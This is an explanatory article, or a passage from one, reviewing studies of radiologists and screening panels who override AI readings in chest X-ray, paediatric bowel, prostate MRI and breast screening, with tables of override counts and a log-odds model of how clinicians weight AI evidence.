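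Martin has since studied all 227 radiologists, looking also at how well they know their own accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time is well calibrated if they are 90% sure on average, and overconfident if they are 98% sure. Overconfident radiologists might reject good advice. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated by one standard deviation gained about 0.5 percentage points more from AI, as large as the average gain. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more.

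The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Calibration was predictive only when Martin also accounted for accuracy. The link was no longer statistically significant when he used another common measure of calibration, or when he included only readings made with the clinical history, which radiologists would have in a hospital. He had not registered the analysis in advance, and he reused the data from the original experiment. A hospital could reasonably tell its radiologists how accurate they are, but it shouldn't use calibration scores to decide who gets to see AI readings.

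### Three radiologists and an obstructed bowel

In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for intussusception on X-rays of 158 young children from two hospitals. According to ultrasound scans, 49 of the children had the condition. Two of the radiologists were trainees, and the third was a children's radiologist with more than ten years' experience. They read the X-rays without AI, then read them again six months later with the AI's scores and a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI.

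| Reader | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year trainee | 59.2% | 51.0% | 55.0% | 92.7% |
| Second-year trainee | 42.9% | 40.8% | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| Specialist | 46.9% | 51.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |
| All three | 49.7% | 47.6% | 77.1% | 93.0% |
| AI alone | | 81.7% | | 81.7% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the first-year trainee, who had been raising false alarms on nearly half of the healthy children. None of the three became clearly better at finding the disease, and with AI the specialist's and the trainee's results were nearly the same.

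In approximate counts, the AI flagged 40 of the 49 children with the condition, and the average radiologist with AI flagged 23. The average radiologist therefore rejected at least 17 of the AI's 40 correct alarms. Among the 109 children without the condition, the AI raised 20 false alarms and the average radiologist with AI raised eight. In the notation used earlier, the net effect of giving radiologists the final decision is about −17 + 12*w*, so it did harm unless a false alarm is at least 1.4 times as bad as a missed case.

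Giving radiologists the last word seems hard to justify here, because a false alarm leads only to an ultrasound scan, which is harmless and over 97% accurate, while a child whose case is missed can lose part of the bowel. The condition would be rarer among all the children who come to an emergency department with stomach pain. If one in ten had it, giving radiologists the last word would avoid about three false alarms for each additional case missed. That would probably still do harm, though staff at a hospital with nobody available to do ultrasound at night might disagree.

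The way the AI presented its readings may explain some of the rejected alarms. The developers had set its threshold at a score of about 0.30, so the AI could count a child with a score of 0.35 as positive. A radiologist who sees 0.35 next to an X-ray could easily take it to mean "probably not". If that happened, the radiologists were using the score sensibly and just didn't know the threshold. With three readers and 49 sick children, the study is too small to show how typical the result is.

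### Eight radiologists and prostate MRI

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, recorded every decision before and after the radiologist saw the AI reading, so overrides can be counted directly. Eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy examined MRI scans for prostate cancer serious enough to need attention. Biopsy results provided the reference standard. The radiologists saw the same three types of image as the AI, so unlike radiologists in a hospital, they had little outside information that could justify an override.

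In the first study, each radiologist read 75 scans, 23 of them with cancer. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's yes-or-no reading with any suspicious area outlined, and then gave a final answer. At least 30 days later, before the second study, each radiologist saw a page showing their own accuracy before and after seeing the AI's reading, and the AI's accuracy. They had to answer a question about these figures to show that they had read them. They then read 100 scans, half of them repeated from the first study and 32 with cancer, with the AI's reading on the screen from the start.

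| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone, accuracy | 63.2% | Not measured |
| Radiologists with AI, accuracy | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| AI alone, accuracy | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Radiologists with AI, sensitivity | 80.4% | 83.2% |
| AI alone, sensitivity | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Radiologists with AI, specificity | 59.9% | 63.2% |
| AI alone, specificity | 63.5% | 70.6% |

The radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI did alone. On the 50 scans that appeared in both studies, the radiologists with AI scored 65.7% in the first study and 64.7% in the second. The second study's higher overall scores don't show that the feedback worked, because half of its scans were new.

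In the first study, the radiologists started out disagreeing with the AI in 181 of 600 readings. The AI was right in 109 of these, but the radiologists switched to its answer in only 29 of the 109. They also switched eight times when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Including three cases where a radiologist first agreed with the AI and then changed their mind, they made 147 overrides. The published counts show what these did:

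| | First study (600 readings) | Second study (800 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer the AI missed, radiologist found | 16 | 15 |
| Cancer the AI found, radiologist dismissed | 20 | 26 |
| False alarm the radiologist cancelled | 48 | 46 |
| False alarm the radiologist added | 63 | 86 |
| Net effect | −4 − 15*w* | −11 − 40*w* |

Both terms are negative in both studies because giving the radiologists the final say led to more missed cancers and more false alarms than the AI alone. It therefore did harm no matter how much weight a false alarm gets. By the same counts, none of the eight radiologists was more accurate than the AI in either study after seeing its readings. One tied with the AI in the first study after overriding it only twice.

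The radiologists did have some ability to tell the AI's wrong readings from its right ones. In the first study, they overrode 35% of the wrong readings and 20% of the right ones. But the AI was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, so they overrode more right readings than wrong ones. To break even at that level of accuracy, they would have had to override wrong readings at about 2.3 times the rate of right ones, and their actual ratio was 1.7. The ratio was also 1.7 in the second study, but the AI was more accurate on those scans, so breaking even would have taken a ratio of 3.2. If clinicians' skill at spotting errors stays the same, their overrides therefore do more harm as the AI gets better, unless they also override it less often.

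The first study's result is less certain than the second's. Chance could explain a split of 83 harmful overrides to 64 beneficial ones, but would rarely produce one as uneven as the second study's 112 to 61. Chen and colleagues probably overstate the precision of all their comparisons, because their method draws samples of 400 readings as if the readings were independent. The readings came from only 75 or 100 patients, and several radiologists can wrongly override the AI on the same difficult scan.

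The paper's most hopeful result came from the first study, where a majority vote of the eight radiologists, taken after they had seen the AI's readings, was right in 73.3% of cases, compared with 69.3% for the AI. That is a difference of three patients. In the second study, the vote was right in 75 cases and the AI in 76. Few hospitals could spare eight radiologists for one scan.

Showing the AI reading first made the radiologists slightly more likely to agree with it. Their final answers matched the AI's in 78.4% of readings, up from 75.5%. The feedback they saw showed that the AI had been at least as accurate as each of them working alone, but it did not raise their opinion of the AI. Their average rating of its accuracy was 2.4 out of five after the first study and 2.1 after the second.

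## Why clinicians discount correct AI readings

In the first prostate study, radiologists mostly kept their own answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Those in the chest X-ray experiment moved their answers towards the AI's, but not far. To work out what kind of mistake this is, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how a radiologist combines their own probability estimate with the AI's.

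### A formula for changing one's mind

The formula uses log-odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the logarithm of those odds is about −2.2. At 50% the log-odds are 0, and at 90% they are +2.2. The advantage of this scale is that evidence adds up: each independent piece of evidence moves the log-odds up or down by a fixed amount, whatever the starting point. The formula is

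Reported log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

If the AI reading is independent of the radiologist's, the evidence it adds is the log-odds of the AI's probability minus the log-odds of the base rate (the share of all patients who have the finding). An AI probability equal to the base rate therefore adds no evidence either way.

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts as evidence only what the AI adds to what they already know. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, so the radiologist gives the AI less weight than their own reading. Automation bias is the reverse. Signal dependence neglect means treating the whole AI reading as new evidence, even though the radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray and the radiologist has already taken some of that information into account.

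### What the radiologists' readings showed

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients both with and without AI. They estimated how much the AI added by using a machine-learning method to predict the experts' verdict from the AI's probability and the radiologist's unaided probability. They corrected for chance variation in each radiologist's readings by using other radiologists' readings of the same patient.

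They then compared three versions of the formula. The last column measures how badly each version fits, so lower is better.

| What radiologists allow for when they weigh the AI reading | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: they treat it as independent evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Their own reading of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Their own and the AI's readings of every finding on the X-ray | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

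The first version fits far better than each of the others (p < 0.001 in direct comparisons). It also reproduces an odd result from the experiment, in which radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. Under the third version, they would have lowered them, as an ideal reasoner would. So the radiologists seem to have made both mistakes, giving the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved and ignoring the overlap with their own reading.

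The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The first version also fitted best with a different statistical method and with a wider set of findings. It still fitted best when Agarwal and colleagues replaced each radiologist's stated probability with a recalibrated one, based on how often the finding was present when radiologists gave that answer. But the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, which are nearly equal and both well below 1. The claim that radiologists trusted the AI much less than themselves therefore depends on taking their stated probabilities at face value. The team had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

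### Two invented patients

The following patients are hypothetical. The base rate is 10%, and the radiologist follows the formula with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own probability | 30% | 5% |
| AI's probability | 2% | 30% |
| Own log-odds | −0.85 | −2.94 |
| Evidence from the AI, if independent | −1.70 | +1.35 |
| Log-odds after seeing the AI | 0.26 × (−1.70) + 0.88 × (−0.85) = −1.19 | 0.26 × 1.35 + 0.88 × (−2.94) = −2.24 |
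| Probability the radiologist reports | 23% | 10% |
| Probability at full weight, if independent | 7% | 17% |

With Patient 1, the AI is confident that the finding is absent, but the radiologist only drops from 30% to 23%. At full weight the answer would be about 7% if the two readings were independent. The difference can change what happens to the patient. The follow-up decisions in the experiment imply that a typical radiologist asked for follow-up once the probability passed about a third, but the most cautious quarter did so at about 21% or less. A radiologist in that quarter would send Patient 1 for follow-up at 23% but not at 7%. If the patient is healthy, that is a harmful override. (The estimation treated every probability below 5% as 5%, so an AI reading of 2% is outside the range that the formula was fitted to. With 5% in its place, the radiologist would report 28%.)

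For Patient 2, the radiologist moves too far. Suppose the radiologist has noticed a faint shadow, judged it almost certainly harmless and settled on 5%. If the AI's 30% is based only on the same shadow, the radiologist has no reason to go above 5%, and the right answer may even be lower.

An AI reading of 30% can be a reason for a radiologist to lower an estimate of 5%. Suppose 1,000 patients have a shadow like this, and the radiologist would give each of them a 5% chance of having the finding. Fifty of them have it. The AI gives most of those 50 a high probability and gives only 10 of them about 30%. It also gives about 30% to 380 of the 950 patients who don't have the finding. Of the 390 patients with a reading near 30%, 10 have the finding, or 2.6%. A reading of 30% therefore suggests a higher risk than the average patient's but a slightly lower risk than that of other patients with the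 same shadow, so a radiologist who goes from 5% to 10% has moved in the wrong direction.

About two of those five points arise because *d* is below 1, which pulls every estimate towards 50%, whatever the AI found.

Patient 2's case also suggests a problem with simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap would report 17%, which is further from the right answer than 10%. Giving the AI too little weight partly offsets the error of counting the same shadow twice.

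A radiologist who follows the same formula can dismiss a correct alarm, which is the override that matters most. If the radiologist's own probability is 10% and the AI's is 90%, the radiologist reports 31%, just below the level at which a typical radiologist asked for follow-up. If the radiologist gave the AI's reading full weight and the two readings were independent, the reported probability would be 90%. This example is an extrapolation, because very few patients in the experiment had an AI probability that high.

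### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Suppose a radiologist gives the AI too little weight but makes no other mistake. With *d* at exactly 1, this radiologist would lower the estimate for Patient 1 from 30% to 22%. If the AI adds as much as assumed in the table, the correct estimate is 7%, so the radiologist has adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough.

If this radiologist asks for follow-up above 25%, seeing the AI reading changes the decision, and an ideal reasoner at 7% would have made the same change. If the threshold is 15%, the decision stays as it was. The radiologist has then wasted the AI reading but is no worse off than without it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for any threshold: whenever such a radiologist changes a decision because of the AI, the ideal reasoner agrees with the change. On average, then, the AI can only help. (The proof needs *d*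 to be exactly 1, and they treat 0.88 as close enough.)

That argument fails for a radiologist who ignores shared evidence, because the evidence they think they have can support the opposite conclusion from the evidence they actually have. If Patient 2's radiologist orders follow-up above 8%, the AI reading leads them to order an unnecessary test that they would not have ordered alone. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that if the radiologist gives the AI any weight above zero, some combinations of readings will lead to worse decisions than having no AI. A smaller weight makes these cases rarer.

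A radiologist who only underweights the AI will do at least as well as they would unaided, but can still reject many correct AI readings and so do worse than the AI alone.

### How often radiologists moved the wrong way

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how a radiologist who ignored shared evidence would respond to the AI's probability. In 22.5% of the readings, this radiologist would move in the wrong direction. The table shows how much radiologists' error changed when they saw the AI's probability, and how much it should have changed for each kind of reasoner. Error is on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error.

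| Predicted move | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Ideal reasoner | Underweights only | Underweights and ignores overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right way, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

In the group predicted to move the wrong way, error rose by 0.042. An ideal reasoner would have reduced it by 0.085, and one whose only mistake was underweighting the AI would have reduced it by 0.060. The actual changes in the three groups, weighted by each group's share, average almost exactly zero. This is how AI readings could change radiologists' assessments without improving their accuracy on average.

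The formula correctly predicts the direction of the change in all three groups, but not its size. It predicts only a fifth of the improvement in the first group and almost none of the harm in the second, which contains more than half of the readings. Chance variation between a radiologist's two readings could explain some of that gap, because the groups depend partly on the unaided reading.

### Do radiologists only ever revise upwards?

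A simpler theory is that radiologists will add a finding because of the AI but never drop one, perhaps because they fear being sued for missing something. In the strictest version, a radiologist reports the higher of their own probability and the AI's.

When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw that number lowered their own estimates on average and became more accurate. This rules out the explanation that radiologists never revise down, because they couldn't have improved that way without lowering their estimates. They might still be more reluctant to revise down than up.

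### Losing trust after a mistake

People may also discount an AI because they have seen it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast either how well business students would do or how many air passengers each US state would have. They then chose whether a statistical model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study.

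Participants who had seen the model's forecasts and the true answers were less likely to choose the model than those who had seen nothing. In the first study, their average confidence in the model was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among people with no experience of it. Seeing a human's mistakes, which were larger, did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. Even people who had seen the model outperform the human were less willing to rely on the model. Participants who were equally confident in both usually chose the human.

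The participants were mostly students and online workers, and they had to choose a single forecaster for all rounds. A radiologist decides case by case and can adjust the AI's answer, which may weaken the aversion. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

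Aversion of this kind probably doesn't explain much of the chest X-ray result. Few of those radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and nobody told them during the experiment whether it had been right, though they could still have decided that it was wrong about some of the example X-rays. The prostate radiologists look more like Dietvorst's participants, because their opinion of the AI did not improve after they saw figures showing that it was at least as accurate as they were. But they agreed with it slightly more often afterwards, and there were only eight of them.

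### No reason given, or an earlier scan that disagrees

CheXpert gave only a probability, so a radiologist who disagreed with it couldn't find out why its answer differed. That could be a good reason to give it little weight. The experiment didn't compare probabilities with and without explanations, so it can't show whether an explanation would have helped.

The other studies suggest that marking the image is not enough to stop radiologists from rejecting correct AI readings. The radiologists who looked for obstructed bowels had a heat map, and those reading prostate scans had an outline around each suspicious area, but both groups still rejected many correct readings. However, a mark shows where the AI found something without explaining why it classified the spot as disease, and neither study had a comparison group without marks.

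Earlier scans can't have played a part in the chest X-ray experiment, because none of the patients had one. They matter a great deal in breast screening, where reviewers in the Scottish evaluation cited an unchanged earlier image as the reason for more than half of their rejections of AI alarms. If the AI couldn't see the earlier scan, rejecting its alarm for this reason may not be a mistake. Calling it neglect would require knowing how many of those women turned out to have cancer.

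### Overconfidence

A clinician who overrates their own reading will override the AI too often, even if they judge the AI correctly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which untrained people checked whether statements were true with help from an AI. They gave the AI's probability about the right weight but too much to their own opinion, and this overconfidence caused almost all of their failure to use the AI properly.

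The fact-checkers had a *b* of about 1 and a *d* above 1, while the radiologists had a *b* far below 1 and a *d* slightly below 1. The researchers, two of whom also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, point out this contrast. The radiologists could still have been overconfident, because *d* only measures how much weight they gave to the probability they had stated. If a radiologist says 2% when 10% would be justified, *d* does not capture that overconfidence.

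Martin found that better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI. This doesn't show whether overconfidence reduces the gain, because his main measure treats too little confidence as just as bad as too much. When he used a measure that separates the two, more confident radiologists seemed to gain less, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

Seeing an AI reading may also change how confident people are. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), only two of 11 radiologists met the study's standard for matching their confidence to their accuracy when they worked alone, but eight of the 11 met it with AI support. This suggests that poor calibration isn't a fixed trait, at least on that task, though the improvement doesn't by itself show that the radiologists chose the right AI readings to override.

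### What the formula leaves open

The weights describe how radiologists used the AI's probabilities, and several different thought processes could produce the same weights. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from wrong beliefs about the AI. A radiologist who thinks that CheXpert is a weak tool, and that its mistakes are unrelated to their own, could follow the rules of probability perfectly and still have *b* = 0.26. Better information about the AI would help that radiologist, but it would do much less for one who already has that information and combines the probabilities badly.

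The log-odds formula may not be the best description either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, then saw an AI's answer and revised their own. They moved most when they had been nearly certain and the AI's answer contradicted theirs. The formula predicts relatively small moves when people are that certain, and it fitted the average responses less well than two other rules. The result may not carry over to radiologists, because the participants were not experts and the AI gave only the more likely answer, without a probability. Half of the participants had been told how accurate the AI was, and they showed the same broad pattern as the rest.

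One proposed remedy wouldn't require knowing the cause. Alex Moehring, a co-author of the chest X-ray experiment, suggested in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI to concentrate on what the human isn't already looking at. Clinicians would then be right to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. But an AI trained this way might be less accurate on its own, and so a worse choice for cases that a hospital wanted to leave to the AI alone.

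## When human panels overrule AI in breast screening

In the chest X-ray and prostate experiments, individual radiologists decided what to do with an AI reading. In UK breast screening, an arbitration panel often makes that decision. The women also return for screening three years later, so researchers can learn how many of those the panel did not recall were later found to have cancer.

### The NHS arbitration study

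Warren and colleagues put AI in place of the second reader in a study at two London services. They analysed data from 45,602 of the 50,000 women in their sample. Most of the others had mammograms that the software could not process, for example because of breast implants or extra images.

The team worked out two results for each woman. In the human arm, they used the decisions that the first and second readers had made at the time. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with the decision of Google's mammography AI. One service arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall. Across the two arms there were 8,732 arbitrations, and 22 NHS readers working in pairs decided them all afresh.

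Each pair looked at the current mammogram and the previous one, if available. They then saw the human readers' notes and, in the AI arm, the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. The software didn't display a score, so a box around a near-certain cancer looked the same as a box around an area that had barely passed the threshold. All the readers had trained on 100 cases with the answers provided, but only one had used AI before.

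The overall sensitivities look low because they count interval and next-round cancers over 39 months of follow-up. In the table's "before" figures, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
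| Sensitivity, next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity (44,879 women without cancer) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 women with cancer and the human arm 403. After arbitration, the counts were 356 and 347. The panels had cut the AI arm's lead from 70 women to nine, and chance could explain the remaining nine.

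Forecasts of AI's benefit to screening can be far too high if they leave out the panel's decisions. Kelly and colleagues ran the same software on 115,973 women from five services, including these two. The software alone had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). They estimated that using it as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. They could model which cancers would reach a panel or a clinic, but did not know what a panel would decide. When Warren and colleagues had panels review the cases, the gain was about 2.6%.

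Google's own *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* also highlights the 25% of interval cancers that the AI flagged, but not the 8.8% that the AI arm still caught after arbitration.

### The 93 dismissed cancers

In the AI arm, the panels rejected recall in 117 cancer cases. The AI had recommended recall in 93 of these cases, and only the first human reader had recommended it in the other 24. Of the 93 cancers, 13 were ones the services had found at the time, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

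The 13 cases are the clearest mistakes, because NHS staff had actually recalled those women and found the cancer. But AI isn't necessarily to blame, since the study's panels in the human arm also dismissed 26 cancers that the services had found. Two panels can reach different decisions about the same mammogram, and the study panels' decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

The AI's recall was not always right for the right reason. Specialists had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women:

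| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In those 36 cases, the AI's recall counted as correct only because the woman had cancer somewhere else. Extra boxes may also have made the panels doubt correct ones. The dismissed cancers had an average of 1.27 wrong boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

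Earlier mammograms probably played a part too. They were available for 75.3% of the 93 women but only 50.5% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The readers knew that the AI could not see those images, and being able to see them usually gives the human an advantage. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI recalled fewer women than the first reader at a woman's first screen (7.1% against 11.8%), when there are no earlier images to compare, but more at later screens. But in some of the 93 cases, seeing no change from an earlier image may have falsely reassured the readers.

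The readers had a low opinion of the AI. By the end, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat" trusted it, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications (specks of calcium, which are often harmless), and twelve said it was unreliable when earlier images existed.

Their scepticism didn't stop them from keeping the AI's more obvious finds. The following comparison is a calculation from the published figures:

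| Women the AI recalled | Number | Panels dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at screening | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Interval or next-round cancer | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The panels dismissed the AI's recalls about as often for women whose cancer came to light only later as for women without cancer. On these difficult cases, the panels made far fewer recalls but showed no sign of being able to pick out the right ones. This would have been hard for anyone, because 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer. A higher AI threshold would also have reduced recalls, and might have missed fewer of these cancers than the panels did. This remains unknown because Warren and colleagues tested the panels with only one threshold.

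### Thirty-three false recalls for each cancer

The panels avoided roughly 3,900 false recalls in the AI arm, or about 33 for each of the 117 cancer recalls they cancelled. This ratio depends on which decisions are counted, and all of the ratios below are calculations.

| Comparison | Cancers lost | False recalls avoided | False recalls avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All panel decisions, AI arm | 117 | about 3,860 | 33 |
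| All panel decisions, human arm | 56 | about 2,330 | 42 |
| Only the AI recalls that panels overruled | 93 | 2,307 | 25 |
| AI arm's final decisions against the AI alone | about 80 | about 1,690 | 21 |

The third row gives Warren and colleagues' tally of overrides, 93 harmful and 2,307 beneficial. The last row is the comparison to use when deciding whether humans should have the final say.

In the notation used earlier, the net effect of the panels in the AI arm is −117 + 3,860*w*. The panels did net harm only if missing a cancer is more than 33 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. We cannot determine from statistics whether it is. A false recall means another appointment, more images, worry, and sometimes a biopsy. A missed cancer may lead to harsher treatment or death, or it may make no difference to the woman.

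As a rough benchmark from existing practice, 18% of the women still recalled after arbitration in the human arm had cancer, or between four and five false recalls for each cancer. In the AI arm, about 3% of the women whose recalls the panels cancelled had cancer. Without the panels, that arm would have recalled 12.7% of all women instead of 3.9%, and assessment clinics would have needed more than three times the capacity. Given these figures, most services would probably agree with the panels.

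Replacing a human reader with the AI adds far fewer false recalls for each extra cancer found. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI alone found about 208 more cancers than the first reader, with about 1,000 more false recalls, or five for each extra cancer. A service could reasonably accept that ratio and still reject 33 false recalls for each extra cancer.

The length of follow-up matters as much as the value judgement. Counting only the cancers found at screening would have reclassified 80 of the 93 harmful overrides as beneficial, and raised the ratio of beneficial to harmful overrides of AI recalls from 25:1 to 184:1.

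Warren and colleagues mention offering some women earlier follow-up or additional imaging, which falls between recalling them now and leaving them for three years. Of the women whose AI recall a panel overruled, about 3.3% had a cancer that came to light later, compared with 0.8% of all women in the study. Their risk was therefore about four times the average, even if 3.3% is too low to justify recalling them all immediately.

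### Would an earlier recall have helped?

Each of the 93 dismissed recalls would have helped the woman only if the clinic had found her cancer and finding it then had improved her outcome.

Many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looking back at 119 Swiss cases saw no sign of cancer in 68.9% of them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used three-dimensional mammography, reviewers judged that 17% of 46 interval cancers had been missed outright, 22% had shown slight but significant signs, and 41% had shown no signs. The share with a visible cancer is probably higher among the AI cases, because the software did flag something in them.

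Even when the AI marked the wrong place on a scan, recalling the woman might still have led a clinic to the tumour. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI flagged a woman who later had an interval cancer, it marked at least the correct breast 88% of the time. If only the 48 women whose cancer the AI had marked would have benefited from recall, the panels avoided 48 false recalls for each woman they harmed.

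The benefit of earlier diagnosis also depends on the type of cancer. Interval cancers grew fast enough to cause symptoms before the next screen, so earlier diagnosis could have made a large difference for some of those 28 women. The 52 women with next-round cancers still had no symptoms three years later, so some of their tumours must have been growing slowly, and a few might never have caused problems.

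Some evidence suggests that AI finds serious cancers. Kelly and colleagues counted 231 cancers that a human reader plus AI would have flagged and two human readers had not. Of these, 93% were invasive or high-grade, though that figure includes slow-growing invasive cancers. According to RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* (2025), the interval cancers that another algorithm detected tended to be larger and were more likely to have reached the lymph nodes. The AI may be finding aggressive tumours that are worth catching early, or those cancers may already have been advanced at screening, in which case catching them then might have helped less.

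Only trials that follow women after AI has influenced their care can settle this. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI in the Swedish MASAI trial, although chance could explain the difference.

### Flags that arrive after the humans have said no

The panels' decisions in the NHS study did not affect patients' care, but the Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues used the same kind of decision in live screening. Two or three senior readers reviewed each of the 1,345 AI flags on women whom the ordinary process had cleared. They recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer.

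Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. An ordinary arbitration had already cleared four of the 11 women. In those cases, the AI flag led a second panel to correct the first. The extra reviews raised cancer detection by 10.4%, with four false recalls for each extra cancer found, about the same ratio as in that centre's routine screening.

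The reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flags, and recalled fewer than 1% of the women in those cases. Apart from a lack of change since earlier images, the most common reasons for dismissing a flag were that the marked area looked benign (30.2%) or was a calcified blood vessel (7.0%). De Vries and colleagues take these quick reviews as a sign that senior readers were willing and able to override the AI. The speed could equally reflect habit, since reviewers who reject 96% of flags will come to expect the next one to be wrong.

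No one can yet tell which of the 1,290 dismissed flags were correct, because the three-year follow-up isn't available. If later cancers were as common among these women as among the women whose AI recalls the London panels overruled, there would be about 43 cancers. The true figure may well be lower, because the Scottish AI flagged a larger share of women and so probably included more at low risk.

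*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar live test at a German screening unit. Two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women, and a consensus conference of two readers and a programme director discussed every case that either radiologist or the AI had flagged. Adding the AI raised the number of cases discussed from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838, and cancers found from 105 to 115.

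The ten extra cancers may have been less dangerous than most. Nine were invasive, but all nine were a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. Lehnen and colleagues raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, or finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. These numbers are too small to show that AI is generally worse at finding dangerous cancers, but they are a good reason to be careful about removing a human reader.

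The acceptance rate was very different in a third live study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software alerted radiologists when they had read a mammogram as normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, and they could then reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, or 48%.

| Study | Share of women the AI flagged | Flags shown after a human "no" | Recalls | Cancers | False recalls per cancer |
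|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, extra panel | 14.6% | 1,345 | 55 (4%) | 11 | 4 |
| Germany, one screening unit | 8.0% | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 14 |
| Germany, alerts to radiologists | 1.5% | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 | 1.7 |

The fewer women the AI flagged, the more often a flag led to a recall. The threshold for flagging is the first explanation to consider, though it can't explain everything, because the studies used different software in different services. If the AI flags only the most suspicious scans, readers have more reason to take each flag seriously, but it will miss subtler cancers. In Scotland, a simulated higher threshold would have cut the flags from 1,345 to 896 and missed one of the 11 cancers.

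The last row also somewhat overstates the benefit of the alerts. Each alert went to one radiologist, and a colleague read the same mammogram independently, so the service would have found some of the 204 cancers without the alerts.

### Tougher on AI than on colleagues

Panels might reject AI flags simply because the flags are often wrong. Sossavi and colleagues ran an experiment in Strasbourg to test whether readers also treat AI differently from a human colleague. Four radiologists acted as second readers and made the final decision after seeing the first reader's boxes. In a random half of the cases, the boxes came from an AI, and in the rest they came from one of five other radiologists. The AI and human boxes looked the same. In a separately chosen random half of the cases, the second reader was told whether the first reader was human or AI.

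The AI alone had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%. The second readers' review of its boxes raised sensitivity to 85.2% and specificity to 79.5%. Both were still lower than with a human first reader, where the final sensitivity was 90.7% and the specificity 83.6%.

The second readers dismissed a correctly marked cancer 13 times, and each time the mark came from the AI rather than a radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that they would correct it were also about twice as high if it came from the AI. Most of these corrections reversed false alarms.

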